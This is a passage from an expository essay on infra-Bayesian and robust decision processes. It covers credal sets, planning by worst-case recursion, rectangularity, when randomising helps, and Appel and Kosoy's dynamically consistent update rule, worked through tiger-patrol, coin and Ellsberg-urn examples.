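| 0.4, then 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

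The causal law for this coin contains only mixtures of the first two rows, so heads-tails is always as likely as tails-heads. An infra-MDP has to allow both 0.4 and 0.7 after every history, because neither coin is ever ruled out. A copolicy can therefore use 0.4 for the first flip and 0.7 for the second, which gives the third row. This changes what the agent can guarantee. For example, a bet that loses 1 on tails-heads, 0 on heads-tails and 0.5 otherwise has an expected loss of exactly 0.5 under the law, but a worst-case expected loss of 0.65 in the infra-MDP.

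An infra-POMDP expresses the law with a hidden state that records which coin is in use. Appel noticed the gap between hidden states and histories in preliminary work, but had not yet found an intuitive reason for it. The coin example suggests that the gap arises because a hidden state, unlike a visible history, can link nature's choices across time without revealing them to the agent.

Research on imprecise Markov chains, which are roughly infra-MDPs without actions, makes a similar distinction. The standard version leaves nature as free as an infra-MDP does, but *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains* (2021) notes that under stricter independence assumptions, the same sets of distributions allow a smaller collection of processes. The hypothesis therefore depends both on the intervals and on how far nature must keep to its earlier choices, which *Imprecise Probabilities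 Meet Partial Observability* calls "stickiness".

### Regular decision processes

In a regular decision process, the agent can always deduce the hidden state. These processes are more general than infra-MDPs whose states are the observations, but less general than infra-POMDPs. Gelb requires that, for any state, action and observation, each permitted distribution gives positive probability to at most one next state that produces that observation. Because credal sets contain mixtures of their distributions, at most one such state is possible across the whole set. An agent that knows the initial state can therefore deduce each new state from its action and the observation that follows.

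An infra-POMDP can express Kosoy's hypothesis that every second bit in a sequence is zero. It needs three states, "free 0", "free 1" and "forced 0". After either free state, the next state is always "forced 0". After "forced 0", the credal set contains every distribution over the two free states. The agent sees only the bits, so it can't tell from a zero alone whether that zero was forced, but it can work this out by counting bits. An infra-MDP with only the states 0 and 1 cannot express this hypothesis, because after a zero it would have to allow any bit.

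According to *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022), ordinary regular decision processes have two equivalent definitions. Brafman and De Giacomo (2019) used temporal logic, and Ronca and De Giacomo (2021) used finite-state machines. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) uses the second definition, in which a machine with finitely many states reads each action and observation and moves to its next state, which determines the probabilities of the next observation. According to *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), regular decision processes can express no more than MDPs with finitely many states, but they describe dependence on the past more compactly and intuitively.

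Some ordinary POMDPs can be treated in a similar way even though their hidden states can't be recovered. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* shows that the agent can use its belief as the state if only finitely many beliefs can ever arise. The tiger example with cameras doesn't meet this condition because, with patrols every year, the probability of extinction never repeats as long as no photograph appears. It is 0.18 after one year, 0.49 after two and 0.78 after three.

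Regular decision processes can't express the coin with a fixed, unknown bias. Their state is a function of the history, and even using the whole history as the state is not enough to express that law.

### Other forms of a hypothesis

Appel classifies infra-Bayesian hypotheses in two ways. A hypothesis is first-person if it has a place for the agent's actions, and third-person if it describes the whole world, including the agent. It is static if it describes complete histories, and dynamic if it gives rules for each step.

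| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | A map from policies to sets of distributions over histories, such as a causal law | An infra-POMDP |
| Third-person | A set of distributions over histories of the world | An initial set and a rule for moving from one state of the world to the next |

We can convert an infra-POMDP into a static hypothesis by running a policy through its transitions forever and keeping only the actions and observations. We can convert a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one by conditioning on the agent's action or policy. To convert a first-person hypothesis into a third-person one, we treat the agent's choice as completely uncertain, using the set of all distributions over its actions or policies.

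Appel's method for turning a causal law into an infra-POMDP resembles Gelb's, but the hidden state is a deterministic environment, which gives exactly one observation after each history and action. The initial set therefore contains all the model's randomness and imprecision. Several starting distributions can describe the same behaviour. For example, a lamp might light with probability one half whichever of two buttons the agent presses. An even mixture of "always lights" and "never lights" describes this, and so does an even mixture of "lights only for the first button" and "lights only for the second".

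Appel also distinguishes three kinds of hypothesis by how the agent's policy can influence what happens:

- In a causal hypothesis, the policy matters only through the actions the agent takes. The hidden state can be a deterministic environment.
- In a pseudocausal hypothesis, the hidden state can be a destiny, with the agent's actions already written into it. If the agent does something else, the result is a contradiction, which counts as a loss of 0. Nature wants a high loss, so it has a reason to avoid destinies that the agent would contradict.
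- In an acausal hypothesis, the outcome can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The hidden state has to include the policy as well as the destiny.

Every causal hypothesis is also pseudocausal, and Appel's acausal class includes both. For each of the three kinds, Appel proves that translating a hypothesis from one of the four forms to another gives the same result by any route.

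Appel proves that every crisp infra-POMDP whose transitions satisfy a technical condition produces a causal hypothesis. Infra-POMDPs that allow contradictions produce pseudocausal ones. An acausal hypothesis requires letting the agent's policy help select the initial state before the process begins. Appel's example is a judge in the afterlife who decides the agent's fate based on what the agent would do in a situation it will almost certainly never face. No crisp infra-POMDP gives this hypothesis directly, because its environments cannot respond to a choice the agent hasn't made.

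All of these translations assume that the agent never dies or loses its memory. Appel leaves open how to derive a first-person hypothesis from a description of a world in which either could happen.

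## How does an agent plan when it knows the model?

An agent that assumes a particular infra-POMDP is true plans by finding the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the agent sees the state, it can work backwards from the last step, almost as in an ordinary MDP. If the state is hidden, the agent may need to remember a long history and even choose actions at random.

### Working backwards from the end

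Suppose the agent acts at steps 0 to N and wants to minimise the plain sum of its losses, without a discount. Let C(s, n) be the smallest worst-case total that it can guarantee from step n onwards if it is in state s. At the last step, only the immediate loss counts:

C(s, N) = min over a of L(s, a)

At every earlier step, the agent adds the immediate loss of each action to the worst-case expected cost of what follows, and takes the action with the smallest sum:

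C(s, n) = min over a of [ L(s, a) + max over θ in T(s, a) of E_θ C(s′, n + 1) ]

Here s′ is the next state, drawn from the distribution θ. With exact probabilities, the maximum has only one candidate and the formula is the usual recursion for an MDP.

Suppose the tiger group can see whether the population is extant, and its loss is 1 for a year without tigers, 0.1 for a year of patrols and 0 otherwise. In the last year, the loss is 0 if the tigers are extant and 1 if they are extinct. One year earlier, if the tigers are extant, patrolling has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.16. Doing nothing has an expected loss between 0.08 and 0.2. The group patrols because 0.16 is less than the worst case of 0.2. A planner who used the midpoint of the interval, 0.14, would do nothing.

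| Years still to come | Patrol, worst case | Do nothing, worst case | Patrol, midpoint | Do nothing, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.3704 | 0.528 | 0.3516 | 0.4004 |

With two years left, extinction costs 2, because the loss recurs each year. Patrols then cost 0.1 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.16 = 0.3704, and doing nothing costs 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.528. Even the midpoint planner now patrols, so the two planners disagree only when little time remains.

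The only new step is taking the maximum over the credal set. Expected cost is linear in θ, so some corner of the set always attains the maximum. If the set is an interval, the agent only needs to check its two ends. If it is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, finding the worst case at each step is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. The worst corner depends on the costs still to come, so in general it can change from year to year, though for the tigers it is always a risk of 0.2.

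All of this assumes the sets are right. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), cover sets estimated from data. If the sets contain the true, fixed probabilities with 95% confidence, the figure the planner calculates is a valid guarantee with at least 95% confidence.

### Planning without an end date

With a discount and no last step, the recursion becomes an equation for the normalised loss V that the agent can guarantee from each state:

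V(s) = min over a of [ (1 − γ) L(s, a) + γ × max over θ in T(s, a) of E_θ V(s′) ]

If the model has finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. *Proof Section to Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* gives a proof by Appel and Kosoy. They first show that the worst-case expected loss over whole histories equals the worst case, over the first n steps, of the worst case over everything afterwards. An agent therefore never raises its worst-case loss by switching at step n to a policy that is optimal for its current state. Appel and Kosoy take an optimal policy and make this switch at step 0, then at step 1, and so on. The policy stays optimal after each switch, and in the limit it depends only on the current state. The limiting policy is still optimal because, with discounting, two policies that agree for the first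 n steps differ in total loss by at most γⁿ.

Researchers studying robust MDPs found the main result much earlier. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) established the recursion for separate sets of transition probabilities, and Grand-Clément traces the models back to 1973. The notes also prove that some deterministic stationary policy does as well as any other policy, including randomised policies that use the whole history, even if nature changes its choices over time.

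The planner can solve the equation by value iteration. It starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 an initial error of at most 1 falls below 0.001 within 66 rounds.

Policy iteration often needs fewer rounds. The planner calculates the worst-case loss of some policy, switches to any actions that would lower it, and repeats this until no action improves the policy. If the tiger group begins with permanent inaction, its worst-case loss is 0.64. One year of patrols followed by inaction would lower this to 0.61, so the group switches to permanent patrols, which have a worst-case loss of 0.42. One year of inaction followed by patrols would raise the loss to 0.48, so permanent patrols are optimal.

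### The game against nature

An infra-MDP is also a zero-sum game between the agent and nature. Both players see the state, and nature responds to each of the agent's actions by choosing a distribution from the permitted set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses this equivalence to compare its results with work on learning in games.

Because nature chooses after seeing the action, the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable. Nature doesn't benefit from waiting to see the action either. In the tiger example, if the group knew from the start that the risk without patrols would be 0.2 every year, it would face an ordinary MDP. Its best policy would still be permanent patrols, with a loss of 0.42. In game theory, these two strategies form an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only its own.

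The game also explains why infra-MDPs seem somewhat harder to solve than MDPs. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether some policy can guarantee a given value, when linear inequalities describe each credal set. For an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an infra-MDP, the question is in NP, because a proposed policy can be checked in polynomial time. Policy iteration also runs in polynomial time if the discount is fixed. But an algorithm that ran in polynomial time for every discount would also solve parity games in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is an old open question. In a parity game, two players move a token around a graph forever, and the winner depends on whether a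 certain number is odd or even. An agent with a moderate discount and a model of manageable size can therefore plan without much trouble.

### Why nature's choices must be separate

The recursion takes a separate maximum for every state and action. This is correct only if nature can choose the transition probabilities independently for each state-action pair, a property called (s,a)-rectangularity.

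Otherwise, the recursion can overstate the expected loss. In the earlier bet on two flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, the expected loss is 0.5 whichever of the two biases is right, but the recursion gives 0.65 because it uses one bias for the first flip and the other for the second.

Linked choices also change what a good policy looks like. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, restated here with losses, an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One leads to a room with a loss of 1 and the other to a room with no loss. The agent returns to the doors from either room. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

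| What nature may do | Best policy | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the bad door once, for good | Pick a door at random, then keep to the safe one | 0.045 |
| Choose one bad door before each visit | Toss a coin every time | 0.24 |
| Make either door bad after the agent has picked it | Any | 0.47 |

An infra-MDP whose actions are the doors can express only the last row. In the first row, the agent needs memory because its first visit reveals which door is safe.

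The middle row is an example of s-rectangularity, where nature's choices for different actions in one state may depend on each other, but its choices for different states cannot. The half-strength patrols from the tiger example, whose risk is always half the risk without patrols, would fit a model of this kind. A recursion still works if the sets are convex and the agent minimises over probabilities for its actions instead of single actions. The best policy is again stationary, but it may have to randomise, and its probabilities can be irrational. Grand-Clément gives a model with two states, two actions and simple whole-number constraints in which the best probability is √3 − 1. Pérez places the threshold question for s-rectangular models in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which may include much harder problems than NP.

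If nature's choices are linked across states, even calculating a given policy's worst-case loss is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof in which the agent has no decisions to make. A token moves along the edges of a network, with a loss of 0 at the starting node and 1 everywhere else. Nature sets the probabilities of the moves, but the probabilities of moving into each node must also add up to 1, so the token's average time to return to the start can't exceed the number of nodes. Nature does the most harm if the token always takes exactly that long, which is possible only if the network has a tour that visits every node once and returns to the start. Calculating the worst case therefore determines whether such a tour exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

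Value iteration also fails for non-rectangular sets, because the error-shrinking operators it relies on do not exist for them (*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2025). The definition of an infra-MDP allows a separate credal set for every state and action, which makes planning tractable but loses information about how the probabilities are related.

### When a coin toss helps

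Suppose a hidden state is either 0 or 1, the initial credal set contains every distribution over the two, and the agent has to guess the state. A wrong guess has a loss of 1. If the agent always guesses 0, its worst-case loss is 1, because the state could be 1. Always guessing 1 has the same worst-case loss. If the agent guesses by tossing a fair coin, its expected loss is 0.5 whatever the state is.

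In a single known environment, no random policy beats the best deterministic one. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* proves this from the fact that a random policy's loss is an average of the losses of the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. With a credal set, randomizing can help because the worst distribution for one guess is the best for the other, and nature has to choose a distribution before the agent guesses.

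Sources differ in which policies they allow. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* lets the agent randomise based on its whole history, while Gelb's causal laws cover only policies that don't randomise. The difference matters in the guessing problem if the agent finds out afterwards whether it was right. For each fixed guess, the law allows any probability of being wrong, so it also allows an environment in which both guesses would be wrong. An agent that guesses by tossing a coin loses 1 in that environment. Two models that are equivalent for deterministic policies can therefore give different guarantees to an agent that randomises, and translating an infra-POMDP into such a law and back can remove the benefit of randomising.

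Appel and Kosoy take a third approach. Their learning algorithm may randomise, but they compare it with the single action that does best in the worst case, where an "action" can be a whole policy for an episode. Each action has its own credal set, so a permitted environment may give every action its worst outcome. If the actions in the guessing problem are the two guesses, the benchmark would be a loss of 1, and tossing a coin could not guarantee a smaller loss.

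### Who moves first, and what nature sees

The coin toss halves the loss only because nature commits before the guess. If nature could choose the state afterwards, the agent would always lose. Papers on robust POMDPs therefore have to specify the order of play. In the example from *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* where the agent could guarantee a reward of either 30 or 150, the guarantee is 30 when nature can set the unknown number to 0.1 after one action and 0.9 after the other. If nature has to move first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent gets 150 by picking each action half the time. Simultaneous moves have the same effect as nature moving first, since the agent never sees nature's choice.

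In an infra-POMDP, nature chooses the starting distribution before the agent acts, but chooses each later distribution after seeing the action. Randomising can therefore protect the agent against nature's earlier choices if their results are still hidden, but not against the transition that is about to happen.

The agent's best policy can also depend on what nature observes, even when the agent sees everything. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, restated here in terms of rewards, the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. At each step, nature has to pick one complete set of transition probabilities without seeing the current state, which it learns only afterwards. In A, the agent earns a reward if its action matches nature's pick. In B it earns nothing, but one of nature's two picks sends it to A. At the first step, nature doesn't know the state, so the pick that denies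 the agent a reward for its likelier action in A may also send an agent in B to A. The agent's best policy exploits this by choosing one action with probability 5/8 at the first step. After that, nature can work out the state from what it has seen, and the agent has to choose each action with equal probability. This policy guarantees 5/16, compared with 3/10 for the best stationary policy. Nature's problem in this example resembles a POMDP, because nature has to plan using beliefs about the state.

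*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* sorts earlier planning methods by whether nature can change its choices and by who moves first:

| Work | Nature's choices | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Osogami (2015); Chamie and Mostafa (2018); Saghafian (2018); Nakao and colleagues (2021) | Can change at every step | Agent |
| Suilen and colleagues (2020); Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) | Fixed from the start | Nature |

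The first row is the closer match for infra-POMDPs. The papers don't state their assumptions in these terms, and one paper can define its problem under one assumption and solve it under another. Saghafian defines the problem with a single unknown model that never changes, but the solution method works as if nature could choose again at every step. Anyone who borrows a method from this literature has to check which assumption the method uses. For the ranger with two valleys, a method built for fixed probabilities would give an upper bound of 3/8 on the loss, but the infra-POMDP guarantees only 1/2.

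### Planning with beliefs

An agent in an ordinary POMDP can plan by working backwards over its beliefs. This is hard to do in an infra-POMDP, because the agent usually doesn't know which distributions nature chose and so can't calculate its belief.

The difficulty happens not to arise in the tiger model with cameras. Permanent patrols are optimal for a group that sees the population itself. A group that sees only photographs can't do better than that, but it can also patrol every year, so permanent patrols are optimal for it too. This works because patrols add nothing to the loss of 1 for a year without tigers, so the group may as well act as if the tigers were alive.

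Suppose instead that a year without tigers has a loss of 0.9 and a year of patrols always adds 0.1. The group now has a reason to stop once the tigers are likely enough to be extinct. Let b be the probability that they are, and suppose one year remains after this one. If the tigers are alive, patrols cut the worst-case risk from 0.2 to 0.06, which reduces the loss by 0.9 × 0.14 × (1 − b) = 0.126(1 − b) on average. This is more than the 0.1 that patrols add if b is below about 0.21. The group should therefore continue after one patrolled year without a photograph, when b is 0.18, and stop after two, when b is 0.49.

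These beliefs are exact because the model gives exact probabilities for patrolled years. After an unpatrolled year without a photograph, b can be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the risk that nature chose. That whole range is above the threshold of 0.21, so the group should stop. If the threshold were 0.3, the group couldn't tell which side of it b was on. It also couldn't assume the worst value of b, because nature's choice affected how likely a photograph was, and the choice that does the most harm after one observation may do less after the other. The cost then can't be defined as a function of the current belief alone.

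There are two ways to restore a belief, or something like it. Nakao and colleagues assume that the agent sees nature's earlier choices, which makes the belief calculable again but is a strong assumption for poachers or prey. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* instead turns the robust POMDP into a partially observable game and tracks the possible histories together with nature's policy. Neither player could know all of this during play, but a planner working out both sides' strategies in advance can use it.

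With this construction, the paper proves that every robust POMDP with a finite horizon has an equilibrium. The agent therefore has an optimal policy, and its guaranteed value is the same as if nature had to reveal its strategy in advance. The standard theorems about such games don't cover this case, because nature has infinitely many distributions to choose from, so the proof needs extra steps. The paper leaves open whether an equilibrium exists for discounted problems with an infinite horizon. In practice this gap matters little for planning. If losses are normalised to lie between 0 and 1, everything after step N contributes at most γᴺ, so a policy that is optimal for the first N steps comes within γᴺ of the best possible guarantee. With γ = 0.9, planning 66 steps ahead is enough to come within 0.001.

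Finding such a policy is much harder than proving that it exists. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard even in ordinary POMDPs. An agent that can't see the state may have far more situations to plan for. Over ten years, a group that can see the tigers needs a table with 20 entries, one for each state and year. A group with only cameras may need 1,023 decisions, one after every possible sequence of photographs and blanks, and each may call for a probability instead of a yes or no. Cubuktepe and colleagues keep the problem manageable by searching only among policies with limited memory. This search can miss the best policy, but the worst-case loss of the policy it finds, if calculated correctly, is still a guarantee.

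## How should the agent update on what it observes?

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can use its belief in place of its whole history, and it updates that belief with Bayes' rule after each observation. An agent in an infra-POMDP has a set of distributions, and the obvious extension is to apply Bayes' rule to each one. This gives sensible answers to some questions, but it can make the agent abandon the plan it had judged best.

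### Conditioning every member

Suppose the tiger group does nothing for a year and its cameras photograph no tigers. The earlier figures for this case imply that the population is then still alive with a probability between about 0.545, for an extinction risk of 0.2, and 0.775, for a risk of 0.08. After a second such year, the range is 0.19 to 0.43. The group can calculate this range from the two ends of the previous one, so its belief state is almost as compact as a Bayesian's.

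The interval correctly describes which probabilities the model permits, but *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) identifies two faults in using it to make decisions. First, the interval discards information about how much probability each member gave the observation. For example, two years without a photograph have a probability of 0.31 if the risk is always 0.2 and 0.18 if it is always 0.08, but the interval doesn't include this difference. The agent would treat two members equally even if one gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.01.

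The second fault is dynamic inconsistency. The agent plans what to do if it makes a certain observation, then makes that observation and prefers to do something else.

Neither fault harms the tiger group. Whatever the group does, a risk of 0.2 gives the largest expected loss, both in advance and after a year without photographs. The group can therefore plan as if the risk were exactly 0.2, and Bayes' rule is consistent when probabilities are exact. The faults cause problems when different choices have different worst cases.

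### An urn with 90 balls

In an example Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A ball drawn at random is red with probability 1/3, black with an unknown probability x between 0 and 2/3, and yellow with probability 2/3 − x. This is a small infra-POMDP whose hidden state is the ball's colour and whose initial credal set contains one distribution for each x.

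An assistant draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent has a loss of 0. Otherwise the agent has to bet on red or black, and has a loss of 1 if it picks the wrong colour.

Before the draw, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow". This loses only if the ball is red, so the expected loss is 1/3 whatever x is. Planning to bet on red amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which loses if the ball is black. Its worst-case expected loss is 2/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

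The assistant then announces that the ball is not yellow. If the agent conditions every member of its set, the probability of red becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + x), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. Betting on black now has a worst-case loss of 1, because the urn may contain no black balls. Betting on red has a worst-case loss of 2/3, so the agent switches to red. (If it could toss a coin to choose its bet, it would do that instead, which also departs from the plan.)

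Judged from before the draw, switching raises the agent's worst-case loss from 1/3 to 2/3. If the agent foresaw the switch, it would accept an extra loss of up to 1/3 to have its bet on black fixed in advance.

A Bayesian is never in this position, because with exact probabilities the expected loss is the sum of what the agent expects to lose on each branch, and the yellow branch adds the same amount to both bets. But the worst case of a sum is not generally the sum of the worst cases. In the urn with no black balls, a bet on black always loses once the assistant has ruled out yellow, but before that, two draws in three are yellow and the agent loses nothing on them. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the best policy may hedge across possible outcomes, and updating every distribution discards the branches that didn't occur.

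### Keeping the scale and the other branch

In Appel and Kosoy's repair, the agent removes the outcomes that an observation rules out, but doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It also adds the loss that it expected on the branches that didn't occur. Each distribution in the set thus becomes a pair (m, c), where m is the remaining unnormalised measure and c is a constant equal to the added loss. Appel and Kosoy call this pair an a-measure, short for "affine measure". The mass missing from m belongs to other observations, whereas missing mass in a fuzzy infra-POMDP represents a contradiction.

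In the urn example, the announcement leaves a measure of 1/3 on red and x on black. The constant is 0, because the agent would have lost nothing on yellow. A bet on black then has an expected loss of 1/3, and a bet on red has an expected loss of x, which is at most 2/3. These expected losses are the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The scale alone is enough here, but not in general. If yellow had a loss of 1 instead of 0, the agent would effectively be choosing between plain bets on red and black. Before the draw, red has an expected loss of 2/3 and black has an expected loss of 1 − x, which can be as high as 1, so the agent should plan to bet on red.

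| Loss if yellow | Bet if not yellow | Worst case before the draw | Conditioning every member | Measure without constant | Measure with constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | Red | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | Black | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 | Red | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Conditioning every member of the set always leads the agent to bet on red, while using the measure without the constant always leads it to bet on black, so each method is right for only one version of the game. When yellow has a loss of 1, the constant is the probability of yellow, 2/3 − x. Adding it restores the original expected losses, which are 1 − x for a bet on black and 2/3 for a bet on red.

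The correct choice after "not yellow" therefore depends on what would have happened if the ball had been yellow. This violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an outcome that two options share should not affect the choice between them. It also matches the well-known preferences in Ellsberg's example, where people choose red over black but "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* calls this behaviour averse to imprecision and notes that models with several priors capture it.

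### The general rule

Let E(f) be the worst-case expected loss when the loss of each outcome is f. For a set of pairs, E(f) is the largest value of m(f) + c, where m(f) is the sum of the losses weighted by m. Let Z be the observation, and let g be the agent's loss on the outcomes outside Z. Write [f, g] for a loss that equals f if Z occurs and g otherwise. The updated worst-case loss is

E(f | Z, g) = (E[f, g] − E[0, g]) / (E[1, g] − E[0, g])

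Appel and Kosoy state the rule in terms of rewards, but it converts directly to losses. In the numerator, E[f, g] is the worst-case loss of the whole plan. The other terms only shift and rescale it so that a guaranteed loss of 0 counts as 0 and a guaranteed loss of 1 counts as 1. These terms are the same for every f, so the agent ranks its remaining options as it would have ranked the whole plans in advance.

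In the urn, if yellow has a loss of 0, then E[0, g] = 0 and E[1, g] = 1, and the updated losses are 1/3 for a bet on black and 2/3 for a bet on red. If yellow has a loss of 1, then E[0, g] = 2/3 and E[1, g] = 1, and the updated losses are 1 for black and 0 for red. The loss of 0 means that betting on red adds nothing to the worst-case loss the agent already faced because of yellow, not that the bet is certain to win.

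The denominator measures how much the worst case depends on what happens after Z. If the set contains only one exact distribution, the denominator is the probability of Z and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. If the denominator is 0, nothing the agent does after Z can affect its worst case, and the update is undefined, just as Bayes' rule is undefined for an observation of probability 0.

The rule also covers an agent with a prior over several partial hypotheses. The agent updates each hypothesis separately, multiplies each prior weight by that hypothesis's denominator, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the urn with unknown proportions and to an urn with exactly 30 balls of each colour. For the second urn, the denominator is always 2/3, the probability of "not yellow". For the first, it is 1 if yellow has a loss of 0, and 1/3 if yellow has a loss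 of 1. The same announcement therefore raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.6 if yellow has a loss of 0, but lowers it to 1/3 if yellow has a loss of 1.

These weights combine how likely each hypothesis made the observation with how much the agent's choices still matter under that hypothesis, so they are not probabilities that a hypothesis is true. A hypothesis under which the agent's choices no longer matter gets zero weight, however well it predicted the observation.

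Kosoy acknowledges that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. They expressed beliefs as rankings of actions rather than as pairs of a measure and a constant.

### What the agent has to know

The update requires g, the agent's loss on branches it will never visit. This loss depends on the agent's policy there. *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)* therefore begins its version of the rule for policies by fixing what the agent does everywhere except after the observed history.

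Appel and Kosoy illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails", and one of two rules determines its loss. Under the copy rule, the loss is 0 if the agent's word matches the coin and 1 otherwise. Under the reverse rule, if the coin lands heads, the loss is 1 if the agent says "heads" and 0 if it says "tails". If the coin lands tails, the loss is 0.5 whatever the agent says. The agent doesn't know which rule applies, and it can't randomise in this version.

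| Says after heads | Says after tails | Expected loss, copy rule | Expected loss, reverse rule | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Heads | Tails | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Heads | Heads | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tails | Heads | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent conditions every member, either word has a worst-case loss of 1, so it is indifferent. Remembering how likely each rule made heads doesn't help, because both gave it a probability of one half. Only the constant separates the options, and it depends on what the agent would have said after tails. The agent should now say that same word. If the word is "tails", saying it has a worst-case loss of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for "heads". If the word is "heads", saying it has a worst-case loss of 0.75, compared with 1 for "tails".

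The rule keeps an agent faithful to its plan, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan is good. An agent that always says "heads" has a worst-case loss of 0.75. Changing its answer on only one branch can't lower this loss, but changing both answers together lowers it to 0.5. The agent therefore still has to search over whole policies, as in the previous section.

It also doesn't provide a belief state as compact as a POMDP's. An ordinary belief has one number for each hidden state, and a pair has only one more, but the agent needs a set of pairs. Suppose the tiger group does nothing for ten years and never gets a photograph. Even if nature only ever picks one of the two ends of the risk interval each year, there are 1,024 possible sequences of choices, although many of the resulting pairs may be redundant. The constants must also include past losses that the group couldn't observe. A Bayesian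 can ignore past losses because they add the same amount to every option, but here the amount depends on which risks nature chose.

The state also depends on the loss function, so two agents with the same model and the same observations need different updates if they have different aims. A Bayesian, by contrast, can calculate a belief before deciding what to use it for. As adamShimi points out, the infra-Bayesian update lets an agent work out its decisions as it goes while staying consistent with its original plan, but it leaves open how to compute the losses on the other branches.

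This computation is easier in some problems. When the tiger group gets a photograph, it knows that the population is alive, and nature's earlier choices don't restrict its later ones. The group therefore needs only one guaranteed value for each number of years remaining, whichever history led to the photograph. Without observations like this, the agent may have to keep track of almost the whole plan.

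### Other ways to stay consistent

One alternative is to enlarge the set until conditioning every member is harmless. In a rectangular set, nature's choices on one branch don't limit its choices on another. In the smallest such set for the urn, the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red after that announcement range independently from 1/3 to 1. The agent now plans from the start to bet on red, and it keeps that plan after the announcement. But the enlarged set allows any probability of red from 1/9 to 1, even though exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. Ignoring that fact raises the agent's worst-case loss from 1/3 to 2/3.

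The ranger who has to choose between two valleys faces the same trade-off. Suppose the roaming tigers go north with a fixed but unknown chance. A ranger who sees clear tracks and conditions every member of the set on them learns nothing about that chance, and so tosses a fair coin instead of going north a quarter of the time as planned. This raises the worst-case loss, as calculated at the start, from 3/8 to 1/2. The infra-Bayesian update restores the original plan. If nature can choose the chance separately after each kind of track, conditioning causes no inconsistency, but the ranger cannot guarantee a loss below 1/2.

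The problem does not arise in an infra-MDP because the agent sees the state, and the credal sets for different states are separate. In an infra-POMDP, each state and action still has its own credal set, but a single choice by nature can affect the probabilities of several observations, which links the branches.

An agent with credal sets can also avoid updating by choosing its whole policy in advance and following it, as Kosoy noted on AXRP. This preserves the guarantee and needs no measures or constants, but the agent has to store a decision for every history it might encounter or restrict itself to policies with limited memory.

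*Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* proposes a weaker consistency requirement that doesn't imply the full sure-thing principle, and argues that models with several priors can satisfy it. A reader of Appel and Kosoy's work asked why an agent should defer to its earlier self at all. In the urn example, an agent that knows the ball isn't yellow might reasonably stop caring about what would have happened if it were.

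Kosoy replied that the same objection applies to Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to past ones. She defends consistency because learning theory defines its guarantees from the point of view of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with the prior. She allows an exception when the earlier agent had reason to trust its future reasoning more than its current reasoning, for example because it would have run more computations by then. Her defence is convincing for an agent whose purpose is to meet a guarantee set in advance. The urn example shows how much of that guarantee an agent can lose by updating each distribution separately, but not that every rational agent must value the guarantee more than its view after the announcement.

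Kosoy also doubts that a good update rule is essential in practice. She calls it nice to have, but writes that good learning algorithms seem more important and that the choice of a simplified update may depend on the algorithm. For example, she suspects that in an infra-MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other, it would lose little by forgetting everything except the current state. Similarly, the outline of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes regret, learnability and planning, but no update rule.

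## What counts as learning when the truth is known only to lie in a set?

If good learning algorithms matter more than good update rules, as Kosoy suspects, the theory needs an exact measure of how well an algorithm learns, and that measure is regret.

### Maximin regret

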